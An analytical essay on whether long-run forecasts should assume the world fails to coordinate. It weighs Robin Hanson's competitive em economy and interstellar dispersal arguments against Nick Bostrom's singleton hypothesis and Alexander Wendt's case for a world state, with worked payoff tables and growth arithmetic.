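# Should long-run forecasts assume that the world will fail to coordinate?

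## What it means to assume that the world will not coordinate

Global coordination means that a government, treaty or shared norm keeps nearly all actors worldwide from doing something that would benefit each of them separately. Many forecasts of the far future assume there will be little of it. They instead describe decentralized competition, in which many independent actors compete and none can set limits for all of them. This is usually a default assumption, which forecasters make unless they have a specific reason not to.

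Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made the most detailed forecast of this kind. It concerns brain emulations, or ems, which are hypothetical computer copies of particular human minds. An em could do a person's job, and making another would require only spare hardware.

### One region that permits copying

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines a contract lawyer who is already an em (then called an "upload"). Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She agrees if she thinks the copy could earn enough to find its life worth living. With one more contract lawyer, the wage falls slightly, and the same offer comes up again. Ems who reason this way keep copying themselves until the wage reaches the lowest that any of them will accept. Hanson adds in a footnote that a handful of such ems is enough, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages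 high.

How low is that? In an interview, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson breaks the wage for a type of job into parts that amount to a formula:

wage = *h* + *T*/*N* + *e*

Here *h* is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, *T* the cost of training an em for the job, *N* the number of trained copies, and *e* the extra cost of getting two productive ems to compete for the work. Training that costs a million dollars adds only one dollar per copy once there are a million copies, so hardware soon makes up most of the cost. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that almost all wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds are available. That is close to a subsistence wage, which just covers the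 cost of keeping a worker alive or an em running, and it is far below what a human needs.

The wage argument does not depend on scanned brains. Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) reaches a similar result for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do all economically valuable work), finding that wages converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce what a human does. But *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) points out that if essential physical tasks take enormous amounts of computing, people can go on doing them for a long time and keep a share of income. Wages may also rise before they fall, because machines at first make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* finds this pattern in a simple growth model.

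A government could try to stop the fall by limiting copies. Hanson argued in the 1994 article that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would develop ems anyway, and the limit would only delay them. In the io9 interview he went further, saying that the em economy would blossom in the few places that allowed it and that these places "would soon dominate the world."

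To estimate how soon, suppose that a region with 1 percent of world output permits copying and doubles its output every month, while the rest of the world, with 99 percent, barely grows. The region draws level after *n* months, where 2^*n* = 99, so it takes about 6.6 months. After a year it produces about 98 percent of world output. The doubling time affects this result much more than the starting size does. A region that started with 0.1 percent would draw level in about ten months. But if output doubled only once a year, the region that started with 1 percent would need more than six years, and other governments would have time to change their minds or intervene.

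The monthly doubling comes from Hanson's reading of economic history in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. World output doubled about every 900 years in the farming era and now doubles about every 15 years, roughly 60 times faster. The arrival of farming had sped up growth about 250-fold. Hanson argues that another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives about three months and three weeks, a range that includes a month but not a week.) The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objected that such an extraordinary claim requires extraordinary evidence, which Hanson does not have. Two past transitions are a small sample, and the seven-month figure is no more reliable than the growth rate used to calculate it.

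The calculation also assumes that each economy is self-contained and that nobody interferes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a somewhat different race without such simplifications. In that race, all countries follow the same accelerating growth path and the largest pulls ahead. No country makes everything it needs. Chip production in particular spans many countries, and any country that tried to make chips alone would lose a lot of output in the short term. A tiny region whose economy doubled every month would need foreign chips and power equipment almost at once, and the other 99 percent of the world could refuse to sell them.

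Technology also spreads, which Forethought finds the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest. This is less reassuring in the copying example, because regions that keep their share of output by adopting the permissive region's methods give up their own limits on copying. Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution is a slower precedent. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, writes that Britain's share of world output grew from about 1 percent to about 15 percent; Forethought puts the increase at eightfold. On either figure, Britain's share stayed far below half, and the countries that caught up did so by industrialising too.

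That leaves force, which Forethought deliberately sets aside. A reader commenting on the LessWrong posting of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that even a small nation with a sizeable head start could outgrow everyone else if the others neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong embargo. One great power might attack alone, but an embargo needs nearly every seller to hold back, which is itself a coordination problem.

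### The collective action problem

Assadi defines a collective action problem as a situation in which one individual gets the benefit of an action and a group bears at least some of the cost. In the example below, two regions, A and B, each choose whether to limit copying. The payoffs are invented, and only their ranking matters. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B limits copying | B permits copying |
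|---|---|---|
| **A limits copying** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A permits copying** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B limits copying, A gets 3 by limiting it too and 4 by permitting it. If B permits copying, A gets 1 by limiting it and 2 by permitting it. Whatever B does, A does better by permitting copying, and the same is true for B. Both therefore permit it and get 2 each, although a limit binding on both would have given them 3 each.

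The same trap can arise with any number of regions. Suppose permitting gives a region a gain *b* and causes a total loss *c*, split equally among all *n* regions. The region bears only *c*/*n* of the loss, so it permits whenever *b* is greater than *c*/*n*. If every region permits, each gains *b* and loses *c*, so all are worse off whenever *c* is greater than *b*. In the table, *n* is 2, *b* is 3 and *c* is 4. With 200 regions and the same *c*, each region would permit for any gain above 0.02.

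Much depends on whose payoffs the table shows. Hal Finney described the problem from the ems' side in *Re: Upload Economics*, part of a mailing-list exchange with Hanson in 2000. Each em has good reasons to make a copy or two, but every copy lowers the other ems' wages, so the combined result is bad for ems. Hanson (2000) replied to an objection to his earlier claim that highly copied ems must prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, since that is what they chose. The table shows why this inference is unsafe, because both regions choose to permit even though both would prefer the outcome in which neither does.

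But lower wages also mean cheaper labour for employers. Hanson argued in a 1994 article that total wealth would rise and that taxes on ems could compensate the losers. Rulers who care mostly about total wealth might prefer permission everywhere to limits everywhere. Regions would then have no collective action problem, even though many workers would dislike the change. A forecaster who predicts that coordination will fail should therefore identify who wanted it.

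Regions that deal with each other repeatedly may also sustain the limit, as cartels sometimes do. But in the copying example, unlike in the table, the players' weights depend on what they choose. The region that permits copying grows from a hundredth of the world economy to half of it, so a limit that covers 99 percent of output in January covers only half by August.

### Four properties that coordination would need

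To hold wages up in such a world, an arrangement would need to cover the whole world, be enforceable, control the behaviour that matters, and last. Existing institutions often meet one or two of these conditions. In the case of the 1 percent region, the arrangement fails because it doesn't cover everyone, which shows that covering nearly everyone may not be enough when the exception can grow.

Rules on copying are harder to enforce than most rules. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying but says that this would need strong surveillance, "which is hard to manage." In IEEE Spectrum, he expects a large black market in cheap machine workers unless enforcement is "global and draconian". He told io9 that the further a minimum wage is above the market wage, the more eagerly businesspeople would evade it with hidden copies of themselves.

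People can enforce an agreement without a government. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots in the 1970s, drew lots for them, moved one spot along each day and policed the system themselves. But an unlicensed em inside a computer is harder to see than a boat in the wrong place. The International Atomic Energy Agency operates across much of the world and can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but Assadi notes that global bodies of this sort generally cannot use force against a state that defies them.

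An arrangement can be far-reaching and enforceable but still regulate the wrong thing. Suppose a treaty capped the number of ems. According to *The Age of Em*, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds, so an employer could replace a thousand ordinary ems with one that runs a thousand times as fast, for about the same cost. The number of ems would fall, but the amount of em labour would stay the same. Assadi argues more generally that a world government, a state with a worldwide monopoly on legitimate force, would make it possible to restrain competition but would not guarantee that anyone did.

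Whether coordination counts as durable depends on the period the forecast covers. Assadi observes that a world government that lasted a million years would still have governed for only a small part of the time the Earth can support life. Over shorter periods, a ban on ems that lapses after fifty years postpones the fall in wages. It may also make the fall more abrupt, because computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban. Hanson gives this as a reason against delay.

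### Four claims about competition

People who disagree about Hanson's starting assumption are often disagreeing about different claims: that competition is likely, that it is a useful baseline, that it is easier to analyse, or that it is good. Each of these could be true without the others.

The most modest claim is that a world without coordination is easier to analyse. Hanson told io9 that he assumes low regulation partly for this reason. This is plausible, because an analyst can use supply and demand to predict outcomes in an open labour market, but must first guess the regulations in a regulated one. Ease of analysis is not evidence about what governments will do, however. The summary of *The Age of Em* describes the book's assumptions as either the most likely ones or simple ones that support further analysis. It gives competitive, lightly regulated markets as an example without indicating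 which kind of assumption they are.

A baseline scenario is a simple reference case with which a forecaster compares other scenarios, and it need not be the most likely one. Demographers, for example, publish projections with zero migration without expecting borders to close. Hanson argues for such a baseline when he says in the interview that we need to know "what is likely if we do nothing" before deciding where to push. But doing nothing special could still result in many restrictions on ems, because governments routinely regulate new technologies.

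Forecasting a competitive future requires claiming that competition is likely, and Hanson does claim this. He told io9 that his analysis aims to forecast likely outcomes, not the ones people currently want. On The Not Unreasonable Podcast, he said that competition will mostly remain strong and ranked it among the most robust guides to strange future worlds. His main reason is that places with costly rules lose ground to places without them, an argument that needs more discussion than the seven-month example provides.

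Whether competition is good is a question of values, and the arguments on either side have little bearing on which world will come about. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* defends rivalry between jurisdictions because it lets people leave a bad government for a better one, and warns that no one could leave a global tyranny. Hanson's *Will World Government Rot?* adds that a single global authority is a single point of failure. By contrast, Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* argues that in a world of millions of independent polities, everyone would have a strong incentive to free-ride, which would make shared goods hard to fund.

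Hanson's views are compatible with a competitive em economy, but not with a general rule that the world never coordinates. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that a world government seems "pretty likely eventually", and he fears it. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he suggests that weak governance may be a large part of why the past had so much competition, which implies that better governance could reduce it. A competitive em economy could still come before a world government, since *The Age of Em* suggests that the em era will last only a year or two by the calendar.

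Hanson is nonetheless the main source for the view that competition is the right default, at least for a world of ems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is the main source for the opposite view. He hypothesizes that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Assadi adopts neither view. He defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, and he leaves open whether humanity will avoid it.

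## The case for competition as the default

Hanson's strongest reason for expecting competition is that exceptions to a global rule can grow, as in the example of the 1 percent region. In a 2008 book chapter about the far future, the exception is a group of colonists who leave the solar system and expand faster than everyone else.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson tries to describe our descendants a million years from now. To make this manageable, he makes strong assumptions and considers only the physical side of life near the edge of a wave of interstellar colonization. Some colonists might strip each star system as fast as possible, while others might prefer to disturb it very little. He thinks which kind prevails depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial period.

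### What biology suggests

Genes coordinate within a body and creatures coordinate within a tribe, but on larger scales they compete for scarce resources with little coordination. This lets biologists predict the rough outlines of life from hard physical limits and natural selection. They don't need to know what an animal wants, because animals that use resources poorly leave fewer descendants. Hanson argues that the same method should work for our own descendants if they are similarly uncoordinated.

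Humans already coordinate far more than other creatures do, through markets and governments. Hanson replies that we still have no strong planetary government, and that the United Nations and global treaties do not tightly constrain most of the ways we compete. This describes the present well but is weaker as a forecast, since the crucial period may be centuries away and human coordination has already grown a great deal.

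Hanson also describes how much coordination it would take to override selection. In his extreme case, a strong and stable central government would last a million years and ensure that nearly all colonists had the same standard personality. Each colonist would work to prevent variation in neighbours, descendants and their own future selves. Colonization would then be slow if they all wanted it to be. He does not call this impossible, but he argues that the chance to achieve it would pass.

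### How distance could end central control

The argument has four steps:

1. Competitive interstellar colonization becomes possible while the economy near Earth is still growing and innovating rapidly. Colonists who break the rules gain little by leaving early, because the centre can later send richer and more advanced forces after them.
2. Growth and innovation near Earth slow down. Later expeditions are no longer much better than earlier ones, so reprisals become harder.
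3. Enough colonists, with a wide enough range of personalities, get far away and keep moving fast. Nothing can exceed the speed of light, so the centre has less and less influence over them.
4. Threats and rewards from the centre no longer change what happens at the frontier. The colonists who expand fastest reach the next star systems first, and their descendants, who tend to resemble them, do the same.

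At that point, Hanson writes, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle."

A little arithmetic shows why slowing innovation matters so much. Suppose colonists expand at an average speed *v*, and enforcers set out *t* years later at speed *u*, with both speeds given as fractions of the speed of light. The colonists have a lead of *vt* light-years, and the enforcers close the gap at *u* − *v*, so they need

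*vt* / (*u* − *v*) years

to catch up. If the colonists average half the speed of light and enforcers with better technology follow a century later at nine-tenths of it, the chase takes 125 years. If both sides have the same technology and both average half the speed of light, it never ends. (These speeds are invented, and only the comparison matters.)

Messages do catch up with the frontier, but slowly. News from a frontier *D* light-years away takes *D* years to reach the centre, and the reply must then catch up with colonists who have kept moving. If they travel at an average fraction *v* of the speed of light, the whole exchange takes 2*D*/(1 − *v*) years. When *D* is 1,000, that is 4,000 years at half the speed of light and 20,000 years at nine-tenths, by which time the colonists who prompted the message may be long gone.

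Hanson assumes that technology stops improving much, and his stated reason is partly practical. Innovations are hard to anticipate, so the only way to see a million years ahead is to assume that our descendants have long since reached limits we can already foresee. The assumption also has stronger support. An economy that doubled every 15 years would grow by a factor of about 10^80 in 4,000 years, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so rapid growth has to end early in a period of a million years. But we can't infer from this who will control departures from Earth when growth ends.

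Colonists spread by sending "seeds", packages between a grain of pollen and a battleship in size, which grow at their destination until they can launch seeds of their own. Hanson also assumes that no seed can reliably cross a million light-years in one trip, so the fastest way to go far is to stop often and build more. Without this assumption, enforcers could fly straight past the stops and overtake the colonists. He further assumes that earlier seeds do little to make the route safer for later ones, so enforcers gain little safety by following them. But enforcers might not have to start from Earth. An authority with loyal colonies just behind the frontier could respond much faster, and those colonies would already have the equipment that frontier colonists must stop to build.

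Hanson assumes that holding a colony takes far fewer resources than capturing one, so even a moderately developed colony could fight off enforcers who reached it. He allows that long-distance weapons might make it practical to destroy a colony even where capturing it is not. The threat of destruction could then enforce a rule. He replies that distant targets can evade such weapons by moving unpredictably. This seems right for a seed in flight, but the argument is weaker for a colony that depends on a star's resources, because it could hide but not easily leave.

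Hanson also assumes that neighbouring star systems gain little by coordinating their development. He acknowledges that in recent times people well behind frontiers have competed effectively with people on them, but he attributes this to economies of scale, which he assumes away for the future. Human history is therefore a poor precedent for a frontier that escapes its centre. The assumption also removes one of the main reasons colonists might want to coordinate.

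Even if all its assumptions hold, the dispersal argument shows only that coordination has a deadline. If colonists with varied personalities are already spreading quickly when growth slows, no later government can call them back. But a government that controlled all departures before then could choose who left, or send only colonists who would enforce its rules on each other. A forecaster needs other evidence to predict that humanity will miss the deadline.

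The argument also doesn't apply to competition on Earth, where light can reach any point on the surface in less than a tenth of a second and a government can see and punish a rule-breaker within hours. The prediction of a competitive em economy, which would come long before most interstellar travel, needs separate support.

Competition would also affect some colonists much more than others, so a forecast could be right that nobody will govern the galaxy and still be wrong about how most of its inhabitants will live. At the leading edge, nearly everyone follows the same strategy and devotes few resources to luxuries, because anyone who does otherwise falls behind. Further back, colonists who have given up the race can keep what they hold because defenders have the advantage, and Hanson calls their strategies "somewhat arbitrary". He adds that a very intense race might favour extreme cooperation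 within "threads", groups of related colonists who keep out predators and avoid sending seeds to the same destination.

### Likelihood, simplicity and tractability

The 2008 chapter and *The Age of Em* each contain several kinds of reason for assuming competition.

| Reason | 2008 chapter | *The Age of Em* |
|---|---|---|
| Competition is likely | No strong planetary government exists, and distance would weaken one | Limits on copying would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage |
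| It makes a simple reference case | The analysis offers a "simple and clear baseline" even if its assumptions are badly wrong | Hanson chooses some settings for their simplicity |
| It is tractable | Selection and hard limits predict what uncoordinated creatures do | Simple settings support further analysis |

Only the first row bears on what will happen. The chapter's argument in that row, the one about distance, is more developed than the book's. In the book, Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, uses standard results from many sciences to work out the consequences, and combines these into one self-consistent scenario with lightly regulated markets. Caplan, in another post at Econlib (2016), quotes Hanson as assuming that social systems will mostly fail to prevent outcomes that many people find lamentable. That assumption is much broader than low regulation of labour markets, and the difficulty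 of surveillance supports only part of it.

Other parts of *The Age of Em* suggest that surveillance might be easier than this. Hanson expects that police could make short-lived copies of themselves to examine private information and report only legal violations. Archived copies of ems could clarify what a suspect knew and intended. He also thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible, because they could run faster than their subjects and put copies of themselves in positions of trust. This weakens the claim that limits on copying are hard to enforce within a country, though it wouldn't help a government find hidden computers in another country that refused to let its police in.

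The em labour market might also be easier to organise than its size suggests. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each made up of all the copies of one original human, and he expects clans to negotiate over labour as units. A thousand clans could agree on a minimum wage more easily than trillions of separate ems. But a clan that stayed out could still undercut the rest and copy itself to meet the demand.

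The whole em economy might also grow more slowly than Hanson expects, which would leave more time to deal with exceptions. Caplan objects at Econlib that political and social bottlenecks would prevent it from doubling every month.

Hanson states his confidence in both works, and it is lower than the detail of his scenarios might suggest. In 2008 he estimated "at least a 5 percent chance" that his package of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants. He reasonably considers this very good for a forecast a million years ahead. The package also includes assumptions about aliens, technology and travel, so his probability for uncoordinated colonization alone must be at least as high and could be much higher.

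In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent whether or not they do, according to a passage Scott Alexander quotes in his Slate Star Codex review. If these minimums were exact, and if the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, they would imply about a one in three chance that the assumptions hold. But an analysis can be useful even where it is partly wrong, so neither figure is the chance that the scenario is true.

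Neither set of figures gives the probability that global coordination will fail. A scenario with a 10 percent probability can be worth studying as a baseline, but it needs much more support to be the default assumption.

### Does competition produce efficient institutions?

Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who liked the book very much, raises a different problem. Hanson often predicts that em society will adopt some institution because it is efficient and competition rewards efficiency. His examples include prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts, and auctions in which people bid on combinations of goods. Alexander calls this "a dangerous assumption for futurology" and suspects that it lets Hanson promote his favourite reforms. Hanson helped develop prediction markets and has spent decades trying to get people to use them, with mixed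 results.

Alexander's counterexample is John Watkins, an engineer whose forecasts from 1900 Hanson had praised. Watkins expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander counts only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions as even somewhat correct.

Any writer who dropped the three letters while others kept them would be harder to read, so each writer has a reason to keep them even if everyone would gain from a simpler alphabet. Competition between writers therefore preserves the inefficient spelling, and reforming it would take coordination. Laws, technical standards and professional qualifications can persist for the same reason.

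Selection between whole institutions could remove such habits, but it takes time. In the 2008 chapter, Hanson says that his evolutionary method needs enough variation, enough generations, and enough stability from one generation to the next. A frontier that expands for hundreds of thousands of years might well provide these, but an em era that lasts a year or two might not. Suppose the em economy doubles every month and better-governed firms grow 10 percent faster. In two years the economy doubles 24 times, and the size of those firms relative to the others rises by a factor of 2^2.4, or about 5.3. If they began with 1 percent of the economy, they would end with about 5 percent, or about 27 percent if the economy doubled every two weeks.

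Faster thinking could help, since an em running at 1,000 times human speed experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. Other firms could notice what worked and copy it. But then the prediction depends on managers recognising and accepting better institutions, and Hanson's experience with prediction markets is not encouraging.

In his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson writes that Alexander accepts nearly all of the book's main claims and disagrees only about how likely the em scenario is and how valuable its civilization would be. He does not address the objection about institutions, but he does answer another of Alexander's worries, that competition would turn ems into drugged workers with no leisure, love or idle thoughts. Hanson argues that these features of human minds arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repair and repurpose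 them than to start again. He says that workers who take breaks get more done and that a wandering mind can find problems a focused one misses.

This answer is reasonable for minds, but it makes Alexander's point about institutions look stronger. If competition mostly modifies what already exists, an em economy might keep many of today's clumsy laws and company structures, with some repairs. Hanson's basic case can still hold, because places with very costly rules can fall behind even if nobody's institutions are optimal. But the claim that competition makes the future predictable in detail is weaker, and that predictability was one of the attractions of assuming competition.

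### Hanson's more recent views

Hanson has since given more attention to ways the world might coordinate. One is futarchy, his proposal that organisations use speculative markets to choose the policies that would best achieve their stated goals. In Overcoming Bias' *Futarchy Futurism*, he suggests that better governance through futarchy would allow larger organisations and perhaps a world government. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, he notes that governments have come to manage more of life, and over larger areas, in the last few centuries, and he thinks the growth of organisations may be the great change of the industrial era. This trend counts against his 2008 observation about the United Nations, because the current lack of a strong world authority is weaker evidence about the future if the scale of government has been rising.

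He does not expect today's institutions to take the last step. In *Beware Competent World Govt* he writes that existing forms of government seem less competent and less accountable at larger scales, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy might remove that obstacle. He has long feared that a world government would decide to prevent colonization of the universe. That kind of control over departures would defeat the dispersal argument.

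Some worldwide coordination may not need a government. Hanson now thinks that a culture shared by the world's elites already makes many national policies converge (*Can Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Overcoming Bias), but he expects the civilization that shares this culture to fall and others to replace it. The interview in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025) presents today's world monoculture as a historical anomaly. In *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, a conversation with Faggella, Hanson warns that the current world order will probably collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. In the summary of a post from 15 October, Hanson (2026) writes that civilizations "may keep falling and rising indefinitely" unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

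The case for competition has shifted as a result. In 2008 Hanson argued that coordination might never cover the colonists who mattered. He now grants that a good deal of worldwide coordination exists but argues that it will not last, because a single shared culture stops adapting and more adaptive rivals eventually replace it. This argument requires rivals. In the past, a failing civilization usually had neighbours who lived differently, but a worldwide one would have to produce its successors from within, which could take a long time. That delay may not matter to a forecast for the next million years, but it does matter to a forecast of the em era, because a world order that is certain to fall within a few centuries could still be in place when the first ems arrive and could outlast the year or two that Hanson expects their era to last.

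## The case for expecting a single world order

Hanson expects any worldwide order to fall apart eventually. Bostrom thinks one will probably form, and that it might then last indefinitely.

### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes a singleton as a world order with a single agency at the top. This agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. Bostrom calls it an open question whether a singleton will eventually form, but he thinks the "singleton hypothesis" that one will is "more likely true than not."

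The definition of a singleton covers much more than world government. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so would a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, or a moral code that enforced itself. Bostrom imagines a code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining, and the code might spread to everyone. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

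This breadth makes the hypothesis more probable, because it could come true in many ways, but also less informative. A forecaster who learned that a singleton would exist in 2500 still couldn't tell whether ems would be free to copy themselves. Bostrom writes that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, but also that one might enforce a few background rules so quietly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it. Such a singleton could leave wages entirely to competition.

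Bostrom's main evidence is that, over history, people have organised themselves on larger and larger scales, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and now regional alliances and international bodies. If this trend continues, it ends in a singleton. He also thinks that better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and artificial intelligence could help a singleton form, perhaps after a single group gained a decisive technological lead. Cryptography could make forming one harder, at least if it relied on strong central control.

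Demand for a singleton might grow too. The League of Nations and the United Nations were both created in response to world wars, and Bostrom suggests that another catastrophe could persuade people that they need something stronger. He allows that demand could also fall if people came to think that a singleton's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits.

Even without a historical trend towards a singleton, one is likely to form eventually if there is a small chance of it in every century. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough security technology might be permanent. If a permanent singleton has probability *p* of forming in each century, the probability that none has formed after *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is only 2 percent, this falls to 36 percent after 5,000 years and 13 percent after 10,000.

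However, Hanson's dispersal argument also describes something irreversible. If, in each century, a singleton forms with constant probability *p* and colonists spread beyond anyone's control with constant probability *q*, the singleton comes first with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), which is one half when both are 2 percent. And if singletons can collapse, they might form many times without any of them lasting. So Bostrom's opinion depends on a singleton being both more likely than escape and very durable, but the historical trend is evidence only about whether one will form.

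### Why a local authority could not steer evolution

Bostrom (2004) also argues, in *The Future of Human Evolution*, that some bad futures may be impossible to avoid without a singleton, and describes two. In the first, uploads save money by hiring specialised mental modules to do their arithmetic, then their writing, then the management of their own lives. More efficient rivals gradually replace uploads who insist on doing these things themselves. The economy could end up full of intelligent systems, none of them conscious. In the second, workers are still conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because humour, love and art no longer help anyone to compete.

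Bostrom calls those who keep their consciousness and these pursuits "eudaemonic" agents. One way to protect them would be to prevent more ruthless competitors from arising. Error-correcting codes could stop random copying mistakes, but minds would still change as they learned and enhanced themselves. Some people alive today would also willingly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which kinds of agents succeed, for example by taxing the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidising complete minds.

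A country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, and selection would favour them. How soon this mattered would depend on how fast economies were growing. If the policy cut a country's annual growth from 2 percent to 1.8 percent while its rivals kept growing at 2 percent, its economy would take about 350 years to fall to half its original size relative to theirs. If uploads doubled the rivals' economies every month, the same one-tenth cut in growth would halve the country's relative size in ten months. (The growth rates are invented.) Bostrom adds that a country that saw this coming might abandon the policy before it fell behind. A singleton would have no rivals, so it could accept the slower growth.

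Hanson and Bostrom agree that local limits lose out to places without them. Hanson concludes that limits will probably fail, while Bostrom concludes that people who want limits need a singleton. Both can be right, because needing a singleton doesn't bring one about. Bostrom does identify a motive for creating one, which would raise the odds of a singleton if enough people felt it in time. But he is cautious even about the motive, because he sees no strong reason for or against thinking that evolution is heading somewhere terrible, and he warns that a singleton would bring a risk of permanent global oppression.

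In the paper, Bostrom also replies to the dispersal argument. A singleton could postpone colonization until it knew how to build colonists who wanted to obey its basic laws and to pass this desire on to their descendants. That would meet Hanson's deadline, but the method would have to be extremely reliable. If one colony in a million defected and spread faster than the rest, a billion colonies would include about a thousand defectors. Bostrom proposes raising the safety standard as technology improves, so that the chance of defection approaches zero.

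### Wendt's argument that a world state is inevitable

In *Why a World State is Inevitable*, the political scientist Alexander Wendt (2003) makes a bolder claim about a narrower kind of world order. He argues that the world will end up with a single monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years, but says his argument does not depend on the date.

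Wendt begins with weapons. Thomas Hobbes argued that people submit to a state because, without one, anyone can kill anyone else. States were much harder to destroy, so they had less reason to submit to a higher authority. Following the political scientist Daniel Deudney, Wendt argues that missiles and nuclear weapons have changed this by making whole states easy to destroy. He adds that the danger tends to grow, because states that can't rely on anyone else for protection keep trying to build better weapons than their neighbours.

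Wendt accepts that fear of war is not enough to create a single world order. Nuclear powers can deter each other, and they may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as they did in the Cold War. Submitting to a common power is also a collective action problem, since no state can trust the others to obey until that power exists.

To get past this, Wendt uses Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. Recognising someone means accepting that they have legitimate standing and that there are limits on how one may treat them. People want this for themselves and their groups, and they sometimes die for it. Those who don't get it will resist when they can. Hegel argued that even a slave's master ends up dissatisfied, because recognition from someone he does not respect is worthless to him. When two groups recognise each other as equals, they begin to think of themselves as members of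 something larger. Wendt needs this step because it changes the states themselves, so that those that eventually merge are no longer the self-interested states that couldn't trust each other.

He describes five stages.

| Stage | What states accept | Why it does not last |
|---|---|---|
| System of states | Nothing, so each may conquer the others | Conquered peoples revolt, and equal rivals wear each other out |
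| Society of states | Each other's sovereignty, though limited wars are still legitimate | Wars become more destructive, and people grow less willing to die in them |
| World society | A duty to settle disputes without violence | Nobody has to help the victim if one state turns aggressive |
| Collective security | A duty to defend each other | A state can still leave and rearm, and recognition depends on goodwill |
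| World state | A common authority that enforces recognition | Wendt thinks that it does last |

The world may skip stages or slide back, but Wendt expects every setback to be followed eventually by greater progress. The final world state could be quite loose. Its members could keep their own armies, and it would not need a single leader. He thinks a completed European Union, extended to the whole globe, would qualify.

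Great powers are probably the hardest case for Wendt's argument, as they have the most to lose. He replies that destructive weapons will spread to small states and groups, citing North Korea and al-Qaeda as examples. Smaller states could also federate to balance the large ones. Great powers would then find it safer to bind themselves to common laws than to face growing threats. But they could instead stop the weapons from spreading, build better defences or make separate bargains with the states that worry them most. His argument would hold only if all of these failed in the long run.

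Immanuel Kant feared that a world state would be despotic. Wendt thinks a despotic one could exist for a while but would not last, because the people it refused to recognise would keep struggling. Bostrom's remarks on surveillance and mind control, however, suggest that a singleton could make such a struggle hopeless. If Bostrom is right about the technology, a despotic world state might be permanent.

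Wendt treats nationalism as evidence for his theory, even though it broke up empires and created dozens of new states. In 1945 most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full members, and he argues that they had to win recognition as separate nations before they could willingly join anything larger. This is plausible for some countries in the European Union. But if both mergers and break-ups count as progress towards a world state, it is hard to know what would count against the theory. Wendt proposes tests, such as whether political authority has moved to larger units over time, but without a deadline a supporter can describe any failure as a temporary setback.

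Another objection is that states define themselves partly against outsiders, and a world state would have none. Wendt suggests that it could define itself against the violent past, as Germany now does against the Nazi state. This might work well for people who remember the wars, but it is less convincing as a source of unity a thousand years later.

Even if Wendt is right, his world state might do little to restrain an em economy. He says that members would share control over organised violence but could keep control of their economies. Such a state might even help the small region that permits copying in the earlier example, because other regions could no longer attack it on their own initiative.

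### Five thousand years of larger states

Bostrom and Wendt both appeal to the growth in the size of political units. Wendt cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that there were 600,000 independent communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. Before this decline, the number had tripled as the population grew. According to Taagepera (1997), in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities*, Carneiro put it at under 200,000 around 9000 BC.

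A simple count also treats Russia and Monaco as equals. Rein Taagepera, a political scientist, instead uses an "effective number" of states, which gives large ones more weight. If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are the states' shares of the world's land, the effective number is

*N* = 1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + …)

If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the world's land, the squares of their shares are 0.2025, 0.0841, 0.0441 and 0.0025, which add up to 0.3332. One divided by this sum gives the effective number of states, 3.00, so the world is about as concentrated as one with three equal states. If the smallest state then breaks into five equal pieces, the number of states doubles to eight, but the effective number rises only to 3.02. Taagepera can therefore leave out small ancient societies that left no records without changing the result much.

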